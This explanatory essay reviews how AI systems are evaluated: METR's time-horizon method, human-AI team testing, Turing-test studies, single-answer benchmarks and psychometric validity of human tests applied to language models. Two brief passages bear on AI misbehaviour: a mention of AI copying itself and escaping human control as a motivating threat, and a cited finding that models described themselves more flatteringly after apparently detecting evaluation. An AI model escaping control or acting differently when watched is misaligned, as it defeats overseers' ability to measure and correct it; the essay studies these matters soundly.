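One way round the problem is to test systems on tasks closer to the work itself. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, does this mainly with software tasks, which it measures by how long skilled people take to complete them. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They cite Humanity's Last Exam as a benchmark filtered to remove questions the best models could answer, and say that such filtering biases comparisons with people.

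Their original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A person needs nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to make a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster.

Professionals with about five years' experience on average made timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR calculates the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. AI agents then attempt each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

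Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure, and it uses the logarithm of time. This means that going from one minute to ten counts as the same step as going from one hour to ten. In its simplest form the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

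where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

By this measure, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

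### A worked example

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimates on the original suite were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve. The formula implies that the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding, are (*t*/*h*)^*b*. At 80% success the odds of failure are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Since *h* is 289 minutes, (27/289)^*b* = 0.25, which gives a *b* of about 0.58. The curve then gives the chance of success at any other length:

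| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

Opus 4.5's chance of success barely changes between five-hour and eight-hour tasks, although the headline figure gives the impression that it can do the first but not the second. It also fails on more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, which matters a great deal to anyone who can't easily check the result. For 95% success, the formula gives a horizon of only about two minutes, but Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure horizons at such high success rates with confidence.

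Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is unusually far below its 50% horizon, at about a tenth of it, compared with between a quarter and a sixth for the earlier models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also draws attention to this gap. If success had a half-life, an agent would run the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate.

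An unusually short 80% horizon could be an accident of the fit. METR's original method fits each model a curve with its own steepness. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a version with one steepness for all models predicted new results better on 11 of 12 measures. Under that version, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model.

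The hours in a time horizon are how long the task took a human, and an agent may need far more or far less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects another common reading, that the horizon is how long an agent can work alone.

### Limits of human time as a scale

Few of the long tasks that now matter most have measured human times. METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of them take eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian find that 29% of tasks lack a valid measured time. The uncertainty in the results is also large. On the original suite, the upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 was roughly 20 hours, 4.4 times the estimate. The new suite reduced that ratio to 2.3.

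A single time for each task also hides how much people differ. When METR tested its method on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A problem that takes a maintainer half an hour could therefore be rated at anywhere from two and a half to nine hours if contractors were timed instead. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better, as one would expect, since neither group knew the code beforehand. METR says that its times are probably longer than an expert would need. An employer considering whether an agent can replace an experienced maintainer should therefore expect a shorter horizon than the published one.

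The calculation leaves out people who fail. On the tasks in the two longer suites, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. A task that one person in five solves counts as a one-hour task if that person takes an hour, just like a task that everyone solves in an hour. Some people may have failed because they gave up early, but the scale still counts failures only for machines.

The time people take is also an uneven guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results, and found that it hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR had judged that correcting for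 this was relatively unlikely to move estimates outside their margins of error. Nguyen and Fithian found that it did for some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they agree that human time predicts AI success well on METR's suite as a whole.

That success may not extend beyond software. METR found little relation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video, and a later study found only a weak one across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. AI systems fail some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, while a program that repeats Shanks's work on π in a moment would have a time horizon of years on that task. Even within software, Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with changing conditions or limited resources.

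The scale also no longer measures the best models reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were solving almost all of it. METR treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, leaves out models above that limit when it extends the trend. METR's plot ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Measuring longer horizons would mean finding tasks that take skilled people weeks and paying several people to do each one. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way on those longer tasks.

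### Measuring replacement or teamwork

Humanity's Last Exam and the time horizon both test an AI system working alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object that such tests make replacing people the implicit goal of AI research. They want researchers to ask how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it.

Kulveit and colleagues object to testing AI against people partly on economic grounds. Technology that complements people's skills tends to raise productivity and wages, but technology that replaces people can push wages down and widen inequality. They argue that benchmarks steer what developers build, so testing AI against people encourages AI that replaces them. The tests also neglect abilities that matter in a colleague, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty.

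They also argue that testing an AI system alone fails to predict how well people will do when they work with it. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI system more accurate could make the person and the AI perform worse as a team, because people found it harder to judge when to rely on the system. In another study, non-experts produced content closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when the model wrote the draft for them.

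This evidence makes a good case for testing teams, but the economic argument has a gap, because Kulveit and colleagues give no direct evidence that new benchmarks would change what companies build. Companies have a strong commercial reason to automate work whatever researchers measure. The proposals could even speed up automation. Kulveit and colleagues ask researchers to publish detailed logs of people working with AI, which a developer could use to train a system to do the person's share of the work.

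There are also good reasons to measure replacement directly. A worker whose job is at risk has as much interest as her employer in knowing whether a system can do the job alone. Kwa and colleagues developed the time horizon partly because of dangers that don't involve a human partner, such as an AI system that copies itself and escapes human control. For misuse, however, researchers should test a person and a model working together, since a model that can't design a weapon alone might still help a person who can. Kulveit and colleagues point out that safety researchers already run such tests.

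Team tests are slower and more expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the participants are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and would keep cheap solo tests for screening, use simulated users in early trials, and test systems close to release with real participants. They also mention Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks the longest tasks people complete with the company's models in real use. The Index also measures tasks in human hours, but the user has picked a suitable task, corrected mistakes and perhaps done part of the work, so the figure isn't comparable with METR's horizon.

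For a first experiment, they suggest giving software developers real problems from open-source projects. Some developers would work alone, some would work alongside an AI system, and some would hand work to it and check back later. In a fourth group, the AI would work alone. The experiment needs this group to test whether the AI could replace the developers. If the AI alone solves as many problems as the developers who work with it, the team's high score is little evidence of good teamwork.

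## Tests built from what people find nuanced

Being good at holding a conversation, comforting a friend or catching sarcasm consists partly in responding as people do. These abilities are more like telling a joke, which works only if people find it funny, than fixing a bug, where success doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. A test of them has to take people as its standard, since nothing else could settle which answers are right.

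Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, make this case for humour, social appropriateness and moral permissibility. They don't extend it to tasks such as proving theorems, where copying people's mistakes could make a system worse. They also see practical uses for human-like AI. People work more easily with a partner they can predict, and social scientists could pilot studies on simulated participants if these answered as real people would.

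### The imitation game

The oldest test of this kind comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?", which Turing replaced with a game rather than answer by defining "think". He argued that if common usage fixed the word's meaning, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd.

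In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most researchers now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. People often quote a pass mark of fooling 30% of interrogators in five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures come from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000 and were not his criterion.

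Turing also saw that a machine might lose the game because it thinks in a way "very different from what a man does", just as slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine. He called this objection "a very strong one", but said that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. Success in his test therefore counts in a machine's favour, but concluding from failure that a machine can't think is the anthropocentric error.

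The cognitive scientist Robert French took the objection further in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagined islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly. They count something as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar, so a helicopter would fail their test.

French thought that an interrogator could expose any machine with questions that draw on associations people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. For example, the interrogator could ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. Most people think it is a bad name but would struggle to say why. The interrogator could survey people beforehand to learn the usual answers. A machine that had not lived as people do would answer differently, even if it was very intelligent. French concluded that the test detects human experience, not intelligence in general.

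### Passing the test

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began with a simpler game, in which a judge talks to one hidden witness and decides whether it is a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes a public online test in which judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games, and real people in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports a later controlled experiment, in which judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, real people 67%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22%. In both studies, judges mistook real people for machines about a third of the time.

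The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* notes that using a single witness weakens the test. With two witnesses, the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person, and knows that exactly one of them is human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report two-witness experiments, first released in 2025, with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 online workers. An interrogator had up to five minutes to message a person and an AI system side by side, and then chose which was human. Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background information. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

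The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI system as the human:

| AI system | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

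The usual standard for a pass is 50%, the rate at which interrogators do no better than guessing. Five-minute conversations allowed only about eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 online workers and fifteen-minute conversations. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59% of games, Llama with the persona in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

Whenever an interrogator chose the AI system as the human, they also took a real person for a machine, which happened in 479 of the 1,023 five-minute games (47%). People lost 73% of their games against GPT-4.5 with the persona but only 23% against ELIZA, so the rate depends heavily on the opponent. The earlier figure of about a third is a better guide to how often people mistake each other for machines, because those judges could call every witness human.

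GPT-4.5 passed with a score of 73%, but it was not really indistinguishable from a person, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than most of the real people did.

### What makes a machine seem human

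The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, though the model knows as much and can reason as well without it. GPT-4o, which can write working computer programs, scored slightly lower than ELIZA, which uses simple rules to turn a user's words back into questions. Any sensible measure of intelligence would rank GPT-4o above ELIZA. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

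Turing expected interrogators to ask about things like chess, arithmetic and poetry, and his example was of a man whose poor arithmetic would give him away. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness human for not knowing something, so a modern machine can be given away by knowing too much.

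Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style can't fully explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than at least half of the real people it competes with. But those people had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen also suggest that they might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

A test in Finland also suggests that style matters. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because models learn from far less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They had the model write its own role instructions so that its performance would depend less on their own skill at writing them. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. When judges relied on language, such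 as slang or a missing comma, they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better with signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes.

Segersven and Henttonen counted the result as a pass because the verdicts did not differ significantly from chance. That standard is easier to meet with fewer judges, since a small sample can miss a real difference. At the usual 95% confidence level, their result is compatible with judges being right about twice as often as wrong, or the reverse. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to check that their interrogators could spot a machine at all, but the Finnish test had no such check.

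Segersven and Henttonen treat the Turing test as a measure of whether someone can pass as a member of a particular group. People can also fail such a test, for reasons unrelated to their intelligence. In earlier research, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

These results support French's claim that the test measures something other than intelligence, but they count against his prediction that only a machine with human experience could pass. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and probably absorb many human associations from it. Questions about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's experiments. Better judges might still prove French right. In a Turing test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen also describe, a model got the slang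 and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Ordinary interrogators also don't prepare questions like the one about Flugblogs or survey people on them beforehand.

The results also depend on the setting. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation. Human judges were right about 73% of the time, while nine AI models judging the same conversations averaged 45%. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) used group discussions in which 17 people and 19 language models judged one another, and models still sometimes passed for human.

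### Benchmarks with a single answer key

Most benchmarks of social understanding use fixed questions with one official answer each, rather than conversation. Ying and colleagues checked nine of them, on subjects such as irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and what the characters in a story believe. They took 30 questions from each and asked 117 people to rate the possible answers on a sliding scale, and then rate their own confidence.

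On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 88%, on simple ethical questions, and lowest, at 45%, on whether a remark is supportive. Ying and colleagues describe the 45% as below chance, but this seems mistaken, because guessing among the three possible answers (supportive, neutral and unsupportive) would give about 33%.

One of these remarks, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is officially labelled "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. The benchmark shows the remark without the surrounding conversation, so it is hard to say whether the label or the raters are right. A model that gets this question wrong may well be responding as most people do.

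The answer key can be right even when people disagree with it. Another question contains a riddle about the difference between jelly and jam, and the riddle's answer is "you can't jelly a clown into the tiny car". The official label is "joke". Ying and colleagues list this among the labels that don't match human intuition, but the riddle is plainly a pun on "jam", and the people who disagreed may have missed it.

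Ying and colleagues also object to how benchmarks handle real disagreement among people. When benchmark makers do collect several people's answers, they often keep only the majority answer, and some leave out questions on which people disagree. Yet the disagreement can be informative. People split sharply over whether "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is ironic, and in cases like this many were confident of their answer. Averaging the answers would make everyone look unsure.

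Their last complaint is that the tasks are artificial. Benchmarks of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and want, rely heavily on a test for young children. The children have to say where a person will look for an object that someone else moved while that person was away. One review found 220 tasks and measures of theory of mind, so this test covers only a small part of the ability. The test and its answer are probably also in the models' training data.

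### Scoring a disagreement

Suppose 60% of people call a remark ironic (answer A) and 40% say it isn't (answer B). A benchmark that accepts only one answer treats A as correct and counts how often a model gives it. One could instead compare the model's answers over many runs with people's answers. A simple measure is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the model's and people's percentages for each answer. A model that always answers A overlaps with people by 60% on A and 0% on B, for a total of 60%.

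| Model's answers | Score with A as the key | Overlap with people |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 60% |
| A on 90% of runs | 90% | 70% |
| A on 60% of runs | 60% | 100% |
| A on 50% of runs | 50% | 90% |
| Always B | 0% | 40% |

The model that always answers A scores 100% by the key but only 60% by the overlap, while the model that matches people exactly scores 60% by the key and 100% by the overlap. A person picked at random would also score 60% by the key on average. Researchers could then report that the first model is better than people at recognising irony, when it has only given the majority's answer every time.

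A model that flips a coin gets 90% overlap on this question without understanding anything. It would get only 55% on a question where people split 95 to 5, so a fair test needs many questions with different splits, and many people answering each one. Ying and colleagues collected about ten ratings per question, which is enough to show that people disagree but not to measure the split. If 40% of all people would choose B, more than a third of ten-person samples will have at least half choosing B.

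Matching the overall split also doesn't make a model resemble any one person. Someone who finds the remark ironic today will probably find it ironic tomorrow, while a model can match the split by changing its answer from run to run. Humanity's First Exam rightly penalised such inconsistency when the question was how many mugs had no steam. Ying and colleagues suggest giving a model the traits of a particular person or group, checking that its answers stay consistent, and then combining the answers of many such simulated people to recover the split.

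### How beliefs about machines affect ratings

People's existing views of machines may also affect how they rate a machine's work. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 people to rate the logic of two texts on the same topic, one by an AI system and one by a person, without saying which was which. The 80 who had first received instruction in logical reasoning gave the AI text an average of 3.46 and the human text 3.78. The other 49 gave the AI text an average of 3.56 and the human text 4.20.

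People who rated the AI text lower tended to say AI is weak at logic and depth, while those who rated it higher tended to say AI writing has clear logic. Cun and colleagues then repeated the exercise with a 23-question survey of attitudes and concluded that people's existing views of AI's reasoning significantly influence their ratings.

The first experiment is weak evidence for this. At least 90% of participants correctly guessed which text came from the AI system, so their beliefs could have affected their ratings. But they gave their opinions of AI writing after reading the texts, and a poor text may have lowered their opinion of AI. The AI text also cited studies that don't exist, so some participants may have had good reason to mark it down. A better experiment would give everyone the same texts and tell a random half that a machine wrote them.

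The instruction in logic seems to have helped. The gap between the two texts' marks was half as large among those who received it, mainly because they marked the human text lower. They also paid more attention to the arguments, whereas the others often judged by wording and personal feeling.

### Human-like, human-level and intelligent

Ying and colleagues call a system "human-level" if it gets as many answers right as people do, and "human-like" if its uncertainty and mistakes match theirs. Deep Blue was human-level at chess but not human-like.

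The Turing test measures how human a machine seems to its judges, while a comparison of answer distributions measures how closely its answers resemble people's. The two results can differ, as they probably did when interrogators found GPT-4.5 more human than the actual humans. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per question measures agreement with whoever chose the answers, so it tests ability fairly only when the question has a right answer.

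None of these tests measures intelligence directly, though some provide evidence of it. Segersven and Henttonen argue that people who dismiss a pass as mimicry underestimate how much competence a fluent conversation takes. ELIZA's low scores support this argument, since its fixed rules could not keep up the imitation. But a pass is mainly evidence of language and social knowledge, and provides little evidence of abilities the judges never tested.

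Social understanding also doesn't require responding as people do. A good doctor can tell that a remark will frighten a patient without being frightened by it. In the irony example, a model might always answer A but correctly predict, when asked, that two people in five would disagree. It would score only 60% on overlap but perfectly on prediction. Prediction therefore tests a system's understanding of people better than overlap does, since overlap measures how closely its answers resemble theirs.

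For moral questions, both methods show only what people believe. A model that perfectly predicted or matched people's moral judgements would also reproduce their prejudices. Ying and colleagues accept that models should not copy some human biases, such as racial and gender prejudice.

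## Intelligence scores without a defined concept

Intelligence, unlike sarcasm, doesn't depend on how people react, so a test that claims to measure it should come with a definition. Turing offered a game instead. Critics complain that later researchers still judge intelligence by whatever tasks stand out to people, without first saying what those tasks are supposed to measure.

Critics disagree about which way this distorts the results. Natalie Shapira, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that current methods make language models seem more capable than they are. Other critics think the same tests make models look less intelligent than they are.

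### The word after "Nairobi"

The argument that human tests underestimate language models starts from how the models learn. In the first stage of training, a model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya," a reader notices that predicting the last word takes some knowledge of geography, and could easily turn it into an exam question. Nobody would write one about which word follows "It was a", but training gives both predictions the same weight.

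The penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If a model gives "Kenya" a probability of 98% and "rainy" a probability of 1%, the penalties are 0.02 and 4.6, and training adds them. Some of the penalty for "rainy" is unavoidable, since the day could also have been sunny. But most of the penalty that the model can still reduce comes from words that no examiner would ask about.

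People are poor at predicting the next token. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports a direct comparison, in which people played a guessing game on a website. Exam questions cover only a tiny part of what a language model learns to predict, and the part people have worked hardest at. By 2023 GPT-4 rivalled people even on exams, although its training had not singled them out. Some people concluded that human tests greatly underestimate such models, and that GPT-4 was arguably well past human intelligence by any objective measure.

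Those who argue this way admit they have no principled measure of generality. They rely instead on an impression of competence across many tasks, the sort of judgement they object to. One reply is that a system so brilliant would have done something people recognise as genius. Defenders answer that people might not recognise genius in matters they don't understand or care about. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test.

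Others question the comparison with people because a person has to learn the guessing game in a few minutes, while a model has been trained extensively on it. The brain may also predict language better than people can report in such a game. And predicting the next word has little value in itself.

The argument does show that exams leave out much of what models do well. But exams can only *underestimate* a model if there is a quantity they are meant to estimate. Hardly anyone thinks that exams underestimate the intelligence of a pocket calculator, and without a definition of intelligence there is no way to explain why predicting "rainy" should count for more than multiplying. The argument therefore depends on a definition, even though it criticises test makers for lacking one. It is also dated, because developers now deliberately train models on mathematics, programming and other tasks that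 people care about.

### How psychologists calibrate a test

Tom Sühr of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and his colleagues worry more about overestimates. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, revised in May 2026, they imagine strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot had died.

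They use a personality test to explain why human tests work on humans. The test's designers first choose the behaviour they want to describe and propose a few underlying traits, such as the "Big Five", which include extraversion and open-mindedness. The designers then write statements that people with more of a trait should agree with more strongly, and give them to a sample of the people the test is for, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.

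The next step is factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that rise and fall together. If people who say they enjoy parties also tend to say they talk a lot, the designers have some evidence of a common trait behind both answers. They drop or rewrite statements that don't fit and try again, usually checking their choices on answers they had set aside. A total score isn't very informative about a person until this calibration is done.

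The evidence applies only to the population that supplied the answers. In a group where enjoying parties had nothing to do with talking a lot, the sum of the two answers would not measure extraversion. For the same reason, nobody gives the SAT, an American college admissions test, to small children, because their scores would be a very poor measure of how clever they were.

### From "dataset" to "measure of intelligence"

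AI benchmarks were first presented as ways to evaluate a program's performance, not as psychological tests. The image collections MNIST (1998) and ImageNet (2009) were introduced as datasets or databases for checking a program's accuracy. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, was introduced in 2018 as a tool for evaluating models on those tasks. MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions from 2020, was meant to "measure knowledge acquired during pretraining". By 2024, the paper introducing its successor, MMLU-Pro, described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence". According to Sühr and colleagues, the makers of those three benchmarks had never claimed this.

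These examples were selected, and definitions are more common in a broader survey. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, so it is too sweeping to say that researchers don't define their terms. But some of the abilities covered in the review, such as finding a route across a two-dimensional map, are much easier to define than others, such as "agentic capabilities". A definition is also only the start of the process psychologists go through.

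Sühr and colleagues use a hypothetical benchmark, IntelliBench, to show what can go wrong later. Its makers collect multiple-choice questions that even experts find hard, and claim it measures general artificial intelligence. Their evidence is that models that score highly on other intelligence benchmarks also score highly on this one. But if the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't either.

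Language models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people in the early twentieth century and called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this research, since it supplies a definition of the term.

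It is unclear whether the common factor in models deserves the same name. Sühr and colleagues suggest that it may reflect little more than pre-training compute, the amount of calculation used in the first stage of training, which grows with model size and the amount of data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results. Model size explained 25% of the differences in that factor, but size is only one part of compute, so this result neither confirms nor rules out the suggestion.

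An average over questions also weights subjects in a way that nobody defends. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in a simple average. A developer can raise the score by training a model on legal questions, but it would be odd to say that this made the model more generally intelligent.

Sühr and colleagues think such claims do practical harm. They say publicity about models passing the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. They have no evidence that exam results influenced these lawyers.

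### One score, two meanings

The main technical objection concerns what happens when a test moves from one population to another. Psychologists often model a test-taker's answer to one question as

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *X* is the observed score and *ξ* (xi) is the test taker's true level of the trait, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept *α* is the expected score at *ξ* = 0. The loading *λ* is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit, and *ε* is noise, such as a slip or a lucky guess.

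As an invented example, suppose that *X* = 1 + 0.8*ξ* for people and *X* = 3 + 0.1*ξ* for language models, leaving out the noise:

| True level of the trait | Person's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

A score of 3.4 corresponds to a level of 3 in a person and 4 in a model. A tester who applies the human formula to the models' scores will put the weakest at about 2.6 and the strongest at about 3.1. All the models will look like fairly average people, although their actual levels range from one end of the scale to the other.

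Noise makes this worse. If noise typically shifts an answer by 0.5, one answer gives a person's level to within about 0.6 (0.5/0.8), but a model's level only to within 5 (0.5/0.1), which is more than the width of the whole scale.

Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. In the psychometrician William Meredith's definition from 1993, a score is invariant for a group *g* if

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

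for every level *y*, where *F* is the distribution of scores. Once we know a taker's level of the trait, learning that the taker is a language model should not change which scores we expect. In the example it changes them a great deal. At level 1 we expect 1.8 from a person and 3.1 from a model.

Researchers can't check the condition directly, because they never observe *ξ*. They estimate the loadings separately in each group from how answers to different questions vary together, then test whether the two sets of estimates differ. Weaker versions of the condition are sometimes enough. If the loadings are equal and only the intercepts differ, a one-point gap between two models means the same as a one-point gap between two people, but researchers still can't compare a model's level with a person's.

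Average scores similar to those of humans cannot replace this check. On a personality test with a scale from 1 to 5, average human trait scores lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. Many tests also include reversed statements. For example, agreeing with "is often quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. A program that answers "agree strongly" to everything gets 5 on the ordinary statements and 1 on the reversed ones. If there are equally many of each, it averages 3, which is within the human range.

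### A personality test on GPT-4

In a small experiment, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five questionnaire one hundred times, keeping its earlier answers in view as it went along, and compared the results with published estimates from 470 people. The statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in people but 0.25 in GPT-4, below the usual threshold of 0.3. Its loadings on the other four traits in GPT-4 were also below the threshold.

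The square of a standardised loading is the share of variation in the answers that the trait explains. That share is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4. The researchers had to leave 18 of the 60 statements out of the analysis because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

The experiment is weaker than it looks, because the variation in the human data comes from differences between 470 people, while the variation in GPT-4's data comes from chance differences between a hundred runs of one system. If one person filled in the questionnaire a hundred times, the answers would vary mostly with mood and carelessness, and their loadings would probably be low as well, even though that person has a personality. So the result shows that repeated runs of GPT-4 don't behave like a human population, but not that the statement fails to detect differences between models.

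Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. The alternative, treating each model as an individual, requires a representative sample of models, and nobody knows what such a sample would look like. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them are variants of a few originals.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises several other studies of personality tests that point the same way. In one, three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and the five-trait model of personality fitted their answers badly even where a standard consistency check gave good results. In another, models described themselves more flatteringly as they answered more questions, apparently because they had detected that they were being evaluated.

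Invariance can also fail between models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models simulated people from demographic details and answered a 44-item personality test. Between any two models, the loadings differed significantly on 16 to 22 of the items.

All of this concerns personality, where no answer is right or wrong. Tests of reasoning may transfer to models better or worse than questionnaires do, so someone has to check. Some useful comparisons need no such check. For example, saying that a model answered more questions correctly than 90% of candidates did only describes the results. But a claim that the model reasons better than 90% of people needs evidence that the test transfers.

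### A definition of AGI from human abilities

The most direct answer to the criticism is to define the concept before testing for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam. The paper's many co-authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

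Hendrycks and colleagues take their account of cognition from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by applying factor analysis to human test results. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into many narrow ones. They adapt it into ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and count a score of 100% as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
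|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
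| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
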